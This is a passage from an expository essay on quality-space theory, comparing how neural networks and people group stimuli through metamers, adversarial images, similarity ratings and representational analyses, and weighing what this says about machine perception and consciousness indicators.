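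Implicit knowledge also requires more than an arrangement of activations. If the system never uses the fact that the tulip's representation is close to the apple's, it is hard to see how it knows that the two are alike. A researcher could test whether what the system learns about red apples carries over to red tulips, although the results would depend on the response, as with Quine's test.

The indicators that Chandaria and colleagues propose for the computational level do not include a quality space. The closest is a world model, an internal causal representation of the environment, which they say should have "a smooth representational space". They think language models have something that functions as an implicit world model, but that it represents how language describes the world and lacks grounding in sensory experience.

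### A quality space would not show consciousness

Finding a quality space in a network, as in a person, would not by itself show that any of its states were conscious. Perceptual reality monitoring theory holds that consciousness requires both qualities and the monitoring mechanism. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* recommends that researchers test for indicators from several theories, treat no indicator as sufficient, and not treat the absence of a controversial indicator as decisive.

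An indicator that most networks satisfy is weak evidence in any case. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* expresses the effect of finding an indicator as a rule about odds:

odds after finding it = odds before × P(indicator if conscious) / P(indicator if not conscious)

Suppose someone starts with a 1 per cent probability that a network is conscious. If 99 per cent of conscious systems and 90 per cent of other systems have smooth coding, finding smooth coding in the network raises that probability only to about 1.1 per cent. These figures are made up, and there is no good way to replace them with real ones. As Chandaria and colleagues note, no AI system has been confirmed to be conscious, so there is no known case to check an indicator against.

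Self-reports are less helpful for studying networks than for studying people, because language models learn to reproduce the patterns of human conversation, and that training could also explain anything they say about themselves.

For animals that cannot report, Rosenthal suggests looking for changes in a scene that an animal misses on one test but registers on another. If confusion does not explain the result, he thinks the best explanation is that the animal perceived the change unconsciously but not consciously. Animals of that kind would have both conscious and unconscious perception.

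Simple networks can show the same pattern. The sphere classifier that Jacobsen and colleagues trained missed changes that a second classifier detected from the numbers the first had ignored. A system that combined the two classifiers would miss the changes in one response and register them in the other, but that would be a poor reason to believe that it consciously perceives spheres.

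## What the mismatches between networks and people show

Four images illustrate the mismatches between networks and people: a photograph of a dog, a noise-like metamer of it from a late stage of an ordinary image network, a copy of the photograph altered slightly so that the network labels it "ostrich", and a photograph of an ostrich.

| Image | People's answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | dog | dog |
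| Metamer of the dog photograph | nothing recognisable | dog |
| Adversarial copy of the dog photograph | dog | ostrich |
| Photograph of an ostrich | ostrich | ostrich |

People group the dog photograph with its adversarial copy. The network groups it with the metamer, and groups the copy with the ostrich.

One grouping refines another if each of its classes fits inside a single class of the other, as sorting animals by breed refines sorting them by species. Neither grouping in the table refines the other, because the photograph shares a class with its copy only for people and with its metamer only for the network.

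Colour blindness follows a simpler pattern. On the standard account, each of a colour-blind person's discrimination classes is a union of the classes of a person with typical vision, as with the toy eye that lacked its middle sensor.

Groupings can also cross between two people with typical vision, because the lens filters light differently in different eyes. Suppose one toy eye has a filter that halves the first band. The plain eye matches (2, 3, 2, 3) with (3, 2, 3, 2), but the filtered eye does not. The filtered eye matches (2, 3, 2, 3) with (4, 2, 3, 2), since both give it readings of (4, 5, 5), but the plain eye tells them apart. Crossing alone is therefore not a sign that a system perceives in a fundamentally different way from people. The network's disagreement with people is unusual in its size, since no difference between lenses makes a dog look like noise.

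The table compares categories, so its secure result concerns recognition. Quality-space theory is about discrimination, and a comparison of discriminations might come out differently. If people can see the speckle in the adversarial copy, they can tell all four images apart, and their grouping simply subdivides the network's. The network would then resemble a colour-blind observer on these four images. The two groupings cross only if people cannot detect the alteration by any test, and even changes of 2 steps out of 255 slightly influenced people's choices.

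Someone might draw any of four conclusions from the table:

- The network has a quality space that is very unlike the human one.
- The network has no quality space.
- The network is a poor model of human perception.
- The mismatch is an artefact of unnatural inputs.

Each of them needs a further premise.

### A different quality space, or none

Concluding that the network has a different quality space requires accepting that its states are perceptual and that its existing responses determine which differences count. It also requires an ordering of the stimuli, which four classes do not provide. The plain and filtered toy eyes group some lights differently but would put most lights in nearly the same order. Likewise, a network might confuse a picture of a dog with noise and still order plain colour patches much as people do. Its colour space would then be similar to ours, and it would differ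 from us only in how it treats whole photographs.

The mismatch gives little support to the conclusion that the network has no quality space. Honeybees see ultraviolet light and are poor at seeing red, so they can distinguish some flowers that look the same to people and confuse others that people distinguish. On Rosenthal's account, this is a reason to think that bees have different colour qualities from ours, not that they have none. The reasons to doubt that a network has qualities come from comparing it with a camera, and they would be just as strong if the network's answers in the table had matched people's exactly.

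A system that labels noise "dog" as readily as a photograph of a dog may not be perceiving dogs. But mental qualities correspond to properties such as colour and shape, and a system could discriminate those even if it were very bad at recognising animals.

### Networks as models of human perception

The third conclusion needs the least additional support, because many neuroscientists propose trained networks as models of human sight and hearing. If a model of human recognition classifies an image as a dog and people see only noise, the model is wrong about that image. Feather and colleagues add that failing the metamer test shows that a network's representation is not sufficient to explain recognition, but the brain may still contain that representation along with others. For example, people use time-averaged statistics to hear sounds, but speech that matches a recording only in those statistics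 is unrecognisable.

Supporters of these models can cite how well they predict brain activity. Researchers usually test this with recordings of how neurons, or small regions of a brain scan, respond to a set of images or sounds. They fit a weighted sum of a network's activations to some of the responses and check how well it predicts the rest. Feather and colleagues compared these prediction scores with how well people recognised metamers from the same stage of the same network.

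| Brain area | Networks | Correlation between brain score and metamer recognition |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 26 | 0.10 |
| V2 | 26 | 0.13 |
| V4, an intermediate visual area | 26 | 0.40 |
| Inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area | 26 | 0.45 |
| Auditory cortex as a whole | 17 | −0.06 |
| Speech region of auditory cortex | 17 | 0.58 |

None of these correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but the two measures may still be related. A correlation of 0.45 across 26 networks would be significant if it were the only one tested, and by a rough calculation the true value could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. The vision networks' brain scores were also very similar, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

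The first experiment included five networks, three of which then ranked first, second and fourth on a public benchmark of how well networks predict brain responses. People recognized the late-stage metamers of all five at close to chance.

A network can predict the brain well and still have unrecognisable metamers. Suppose a brain cell responds to an animal's shape and a network unit responds to its fur. If the two features always vary together in photographs, the unit predicts the cell perfectly, and testing more photographs cannot reveal the difference between them. A metamer only has to match the fur, so its shape comes from the starting noise, and the cell and the unit respond differently to it.

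### Whether unnatural inputs are to blame

Networks often behave like people on natural stimuli. Feather and colleagues mention similarities in how the two recognize objects and speech, locate sounds and judge pitch. A defender of the networks can therefore argue that the mismatch arises only for inputs that nobody encounters outside a laboratory.

This resolves the mismatch only if natural inputs are the only ones that matter. An engineer who wants to sort holiday photographs can reasonably assume so, but someone who wants to know what a system discards can't, because unnatural stimuli are often the best evidence of that. Maxwell's observers mixed three spectral lights, which hardly anyone sees in daily life, and their matches helped to establish how colour vision works. Quality-space theory also covers every stimulus a perceiver can discriminate, however rare.

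Some of the inputs that networks and people judge differently look natural or nearly so. An adversarial copy of an ordinary photograph may differ from the original by only a few brightness levels, and the images that Jacobsen and colleagues made with a reversible network looked close to natural.

Natural stimuli can also fail to distinguish rival models. Models that differ in theory often make indistinguishable predictions about how similar people will find two randomly chosen faces. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared six networks with the same architecture but different training tasks. In addition to random pairs, the researchers synthesized "controversial" pairs of faces to make the networks' predictions differ, and they collected judgments of both kinds of pair from 864 people. Networks trained on natural images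 typically matched people's judgments better than those trained on synthetic images. The controversial stimuli were still faces, so a stimulus doesn't have to look like noise to expose a difference between models.

### When similarity judgments agree

The closest agreement with people comes from models that can discuss images. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked several of these models to rate the visual similarity of rocks from 1 to 9. The 360 photographs made 64,620 pairs. The researchers used multidimensional scaling to turn each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional space, then rotated and stretched that space to fit one derived from people's ratings. For ResNet50, which cannot give ratings, they used distances between activations.

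They also tested whether each space could predict how people had sorted 120 of the rocks into ten categories. Their method assumes that people compare a rock with the examples they have learned, and that similarity falls off exponentially with distance in the space. The chance of choosing a category then depends on the rock's total similarity to that category's examples, relative to its similarity to all the examples combined. In the table, the middle columns give correlations with the human dimensions, and the last gives the share of the variance in people's choices that each space explained.

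| Source of the space | Lightness | Shininess | Red–green hue | Choices explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | – | – | – | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 75.7% |
| ResNet50 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 55.0% |

GPT-4o's ratings predicted people's choices better than people's own ratings did. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model gives a less noisy version of the human space, which is plausible because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. When they added five more features of the rocks and let the dimensions have different weights, the advantage nearly disappeared (92.8 per cent with GPT-4o's ratings against 92.1 with people's).

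These results count against any general claim that artificial networks arrange stimuli in an inhuman way. They don't show how a vision-language model would respond to the four images, because the experiment included no metamers or adversarial examples. A model could rate rocks just as people do and still have the same activations for some patch of noise as for granite. Sanders and colleagues caution that similar geometry does not imply similar mechanisms, and that the models may not rely on the same visual features as people. Three of the four vision-language models they studied most closely have published weights, so researchers could try to synthesize metamers for those models and have the same models rate them.

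Comparisons based on activations have another problem, which *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) demonstrates with a network of four units. Together, the units encode a direction on a circle, such as a compass bearing. Each unit has a preferred direction, and its activation is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the input, or zero if the cosine is negative. The table compares two versions of the network that differ only in their units' preferred directions.

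| Preferred directions | Code for east | Code for north | Distance from east to north | Distance from east to west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, north, west, south | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| North-east, north-west, south-west, south-east | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.41 |

A simple readout can recover the direction exactly from either version. But in the first, east is as far from north as from west, while in the second, east is closer to north than to west. Someone who compared these distances would conclude that the two networks organise directions differently, although they do the same job equally well.

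Counting just noticeable steps removes the discrepancy in this example. In both networks, the activations trace a quarter of a circle as the input turns from east to north, and half a circle as it turns from east to west. If compass directions are the only inputs, there are therefore twice as many steps from east to west as from east to north in both. This favours Rosenthal's way of measuring similarity over comparing activations directly.

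The effect also appears in trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct rotated versions of a handwritten Japanese character. The units' preferred rotations differed between networks. The further apart they were in two networks, the less similar the networks were by a standard measure (a correlation of −0.91). But where the preferred rotations fell had no clear relation to how well a network reconstructed the images.

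More units reduce the problem. In the simple model, moving the preferred directions can change the similarity of east and north by 0.5 with four units, about 0.1 with eight and about 0.02 with sixteen. However, training can silence many of a network's units, which brings the problem back. The two versions are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike. Earlier studies found the opposite error, in which very dissimilar systems get high similarity scores.

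### Whether people have private invariances

Feather and colleagues could not test whether each person also has invariances that nobody else shares. People do have some small ones in colour vision, because the lenses of their eyes differ, so two colours can match for one person but not for another. Larger ones could easily go unnoticed, since people mostly look at natural scenes, and systems with different invariances can agree about those.

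*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports that 246 people disagreed about some synthesized images of handwritten digits, which were made to lie on the border between two of a network's categories. But with roughly six judgments per image, it is hard to tell lasting differences between people from guesses about an ambiguous digit. Even a lasting disagreement about whether a shape is a 3 or a 5 would not show that anyone confuses a digit with noise.

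Kamao and colleagues search for human metamers more directly, using people's responses to adjust the images during the experiment:

1. Show a photograph and an altered version briefly, one after the other, and then repeat one of them.
2. Ask the person which of the two the last image repeats.
3. After two correct answers in a row, make the alteration smaller. After an error, make it larger.

The size of the alteration settles where two correct answers in a row have a 50 per cent chance. If p is the chance of one correct answer, then p² = 0.5 and p is about 0.71, so the method finds a just noticeable difference at 71 per cent correct.

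Kamao and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet50 only to determine the kinds of alteration, such as a change in how strongly certain units are active together. They tested eight people on three kinds at each of three stages, with images shown 4 to 12 degrees from the centre of gaze. People's thresholds for these alterations were fairly similar, with a standard deviation between about 10 and 20 per cent of the average, and some of that variation must be measurement error.

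This is weak evidence against private invariances, because a few kinds of alteration are a tiny sample of the ways an image can change. The search also works outwards from the photograph and stops where the person notices a change, so it misses any metamer beyond that point. For example, gradual fading from the brightness values (0.8, 0.2) would never reach (0.2, 0.8), even for the small network that responds only to the difference between two pixels.

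People in this experiment were less sensitive to alterations defined at the network's first stage than to those defined at later stages. This is compatible with the finding that late-stage metamers are the unrecognisable ones, because the two experiments tested different things. Feather and colleagues kept the activations the same and tested whether people could still recognise the image, while Kamao and colleagues changed the activations and tested whether people noticed. An early stage can preserve all the information people need to recognise an image and also respond to many changes they don't notice.

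Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding*, used a different method to find scenes that people judge to be the same. They tracked where people looked in a photograph. During a five-second pause, an image generator built a new scene from the details at those points and a blurred version of the rest. People then saw either the original or the new scene for a fifth of a second and answered "same" or "different". The 45 participants judged 29.4 per cent of the generated scenes to be the same as the original.

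In a second experiment, with ten people, the rate of "same" answers rose to 54.5 per cent although the generator had not changed. Raina and colleagues think that some much poorer images in that experiment made people more willing to answer "same". Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the rise could occur with no change in what people can tell apart. For example, if "same" answers to truly identical pairs had gone from 80 to 93 per cent, greater willingness to answer "same" would explain the whole rise. A rate of "same" answers therefore measures discrimination only when the answers to identical pairs are also taken into account.

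Because of the five-second pause, the task also tests what people remember of a scene, not only what they can see. Similarity of content predicted "same" answers, while similarity of individual pixels did not. But a model that combined eight measures explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Like the generator Tausani and colleagues used for networks, this one favours realistic scenes, so the search could not find a noise-like metamer for a person even if one existed.

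### Single tasks and separate directions

The networks in most of these comparisons perform one task, whereas human vision serves many. The recognition test makes the comparison fairer because people only have to give a category, but they still can't recognize a dog in many late-stage metamers of dog images. This mismatch therefore still counts against the networks as models of human recognition, although the difference in the number of tasks may help to explain it.

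The comparison between networks and people is harder to make fair for quality spaces. If any existing response can reveal a difference, a person can reveal one by naming a thing, matching its colour, pointing to it or saying which way it faces. A network that outputs only category labels and their probabilities has few ways to do so, and its discrimination classes may be coarse for that reason alone.

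Feather and colleagues suggest that having many tasks may lead the brain to organise information differently. On this hypothesis, the brain represents an object's identity and the viewpoint in independent directions of one representation, and does the same for a word and the voice that speaks it. A later process can then read off the object and ignore the viewpoint, so the brain reaches a stable answer without giving different inputs the same representation.

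Suppose one system's late stage keeps only a number o for the object, while another's keeps both o and a number v for the viewpoint. If both systems use only o to name the object, they will agree on the label for every image. But their metamers for a photograph of a dog can differ. The first system's can show the dog from any side, while the second's must show it from the same side as the photograph because v has to match too.

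Losing information about viewpoint would not by itself make a metamer unrecognisable, since people can recognise a dog from behind. But a network that has to keep track of viewpoint is more likely to represent shape, because fur alone does not show which way an animal faces. Such a network would also be closer to Rosenthal's account, in which each perceptible property has its own quality space.

A network can keep all the information in an image and still classify it differently from people. Jacobsen and colleagues built a reversible classifier that kept everything about an image, yet they could change what the image showed without changing its category scores. To match people's judgments, the direction a readout uses for "dog" also has to follow what people recognise as a dog.

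The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. The CLIP networks learned from captions, which mention more than one object category, but people still could not recognise their late-stage metamers. Feather and colleagues think generative models, which estimate how likely an image is given its causes, are more promising. In 2023, however, they knew of no way to build one that recognises objects as well as people do.

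In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, one of the networks that best matched people's judgments had learned inverse rendering, which means working out from a picture what caused its appearance, such as shape and lighting. That fits the hypothesis, but networks trained to identify faces or classify objects were also among the best, and those tasks reward ignoring pose. Metamers of the inverse-rendering network would be a more direct test. If the network keeps a face and its pose in separate directions, as the hypothesis proposes for the brain, people should be able to recognise the face in a late-stage metamer and see which way it is turned.
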